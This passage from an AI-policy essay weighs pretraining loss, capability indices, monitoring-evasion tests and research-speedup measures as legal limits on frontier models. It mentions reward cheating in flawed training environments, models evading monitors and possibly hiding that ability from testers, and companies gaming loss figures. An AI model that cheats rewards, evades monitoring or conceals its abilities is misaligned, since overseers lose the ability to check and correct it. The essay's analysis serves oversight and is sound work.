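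A limit based on loss could take effect early, because a company knows a model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning has turned the model into a capable agent. Lorica adds that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

A limit on loss also looks better than a limit on training compute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A compute limit at that level would not have covered any of those models. Unlike compute, loss reflects the effect of better algorithms. Cotra, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a natural metric for setting limits.

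But loss can't measure how far a model exceeds people, because no loss value corresponds to the best human doctor or hacker. It also doesn't indicate which abilities a model will have. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's figures by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A government could set a limit at a loss of 0.70, but it would be guessing at what the limit prevented.

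Kaplan agrees that companies should share their models' losses and wants to work together on measures, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

First, loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. This is a serious defect because a safety limit has to establish that a model is *not* too capable, and a high loss isn't good evidence of that.

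Loss is also easy to game. 凤凰网 explains that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. For example, it might leave some of the code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later.

Even an honest company can report a misleading loss figure, because the average loss per token depends on how its software splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 900. If the software splits the document into 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.90. If different software splits it into 1,250 tokens and the total stays the same, the average is 0.72, which would look like a breakthrough on OpenAI's curve. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and an outside body could test every company on the same secret text. Neither step would stop a company from deliberately moving part of a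 model's training to a later stage.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Flawed training environments can reward cheating, for example. Anthropic has thousands of environments and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes a related worry, that companies could look for better ways to train while they wait for permission to cross a limit.

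These objections are strong against a limit based only on loss, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. If a second limit covered the finished model, a company would gain less by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning. The choice of those other measurements therefore matters at least as much as the choice of loss.

### The alternatives that Kaplan proposes

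Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss:

- the capability of the finished model, for example on Epoch's index
- the model's ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

He would also place independent auditors inside the companies, because outsiders can't test models that are only available internally.

A limit based on a capability index would apply to o3 before GPT-4.5, as it should. But the index averages many benchmarks, so the jagged model could be superhuman at hacking and still stay below the limit because it is weak at other tasks. An index is therefore better for tracking overall progress than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

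The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to what the loss-of-control argument is about. A test for it would flag the jagged model if it were good at hiding its actions, even if it taught badly. But a model that can hide its actions from a monitor might also be able to hide this ability from its testers.

Speeding up AI research is the hardest of the three to measure. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its assessment, yet its researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic says it made redactions to avoid helping other developers. That may be a legitimate reason, but the redactions force outsiders to take the conclusion largely on trust. A government auditor with a legal right to see the evidence could do better.

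Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes simpler measures: how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The share of work that AI does is easier to measure than how much AI speeds up research, but it can be misleading. If researchers spent 30% of their time writing code and AI could do all of that work instantly, AI would write 100% of the code, but research would go only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7).

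Kaplan's measures could support the speed limit that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. One version of the speed limit would forbid companies from using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research until a set number of days after its training. Checking compliance would require deciding which models advance the frontier, but not whether any of them is superintelligent.

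### Rules that name measurable abilities

A law can work even when the idea behind it is vague. Police can enforce a precise limit on blood alcohol, for example, without having to define "drunk". Legislators could likewise use "superintelligence" to explain why they wanted a law, but write the law itself about hacking, help with biological weapons, evading monitoring and automated AI research. The EU AI Act already regulates general-purpose models without mentioning superhuman ability.

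AI companies' own safety frameworks generally name dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. The funder Open Philanthropy points out that people with very different expectations about AI progress can accept these if-then commitments, since the restrictions apply only if a model reaches the threshold. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away should expect the rule to impose little burden in the meantime.

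The jagged model poses no special problem for a rule of this kind, because its poor translations are irrelevant if it exceeds the limit for hacking. The rule could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to list, or one that came from several abilities each just under its limit. A general measure such as loss or an index would be useful here as an early warning that a new model needs more thorough testing.

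The bigger problem is that hacking ability, unlike blood alcohol, is not easy to measure. Open Philanthropy warns that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role governments and companies expect of them. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives one reason. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing an upper limit on the risk it poses. Failing a hard test is some evidence of such a limit, but when a model passes every available test, the results provide none.

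This has already happened with hacking. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's own framework. Even though the threshold concerned a single domain, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had crossed it. Legislators would have to decide how to treat such cases, because a rule that applies only once someone has proved the danger would allow the model, while one that requires the developer to prove safety would block it.

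Even a model that fails every test of a dangerous task may still succeed at it occasionally. If it fails all of *n* independent attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, the rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 successes in a million attempts.

The LessWrong post suggests using previously unsolved problems as tests, because they are harder to exhaust. This works for mathematics, and something similar might work for hacking, where the tests could be well-defended systems that nobody has broken into. It wouldn't work for biological weapons, because no one should run the full experiment.

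Some limits don't require testing a model's abilities. In October 2026, several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, suggested capping how intelligent future systems may become, but they offered few details. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) observes that a lot depends on how people would define and assess intelligence. Newton's list of possible approaches includes restrictions on using frontier models for AI research, on the computing power available to a system and on how many copies of itself it may run. An inspector could count copies and computers without deciding whether a model was superhuman. But Newton notes that the means to enforce such limits don't exist yet, and that no company or country could impose them alone.
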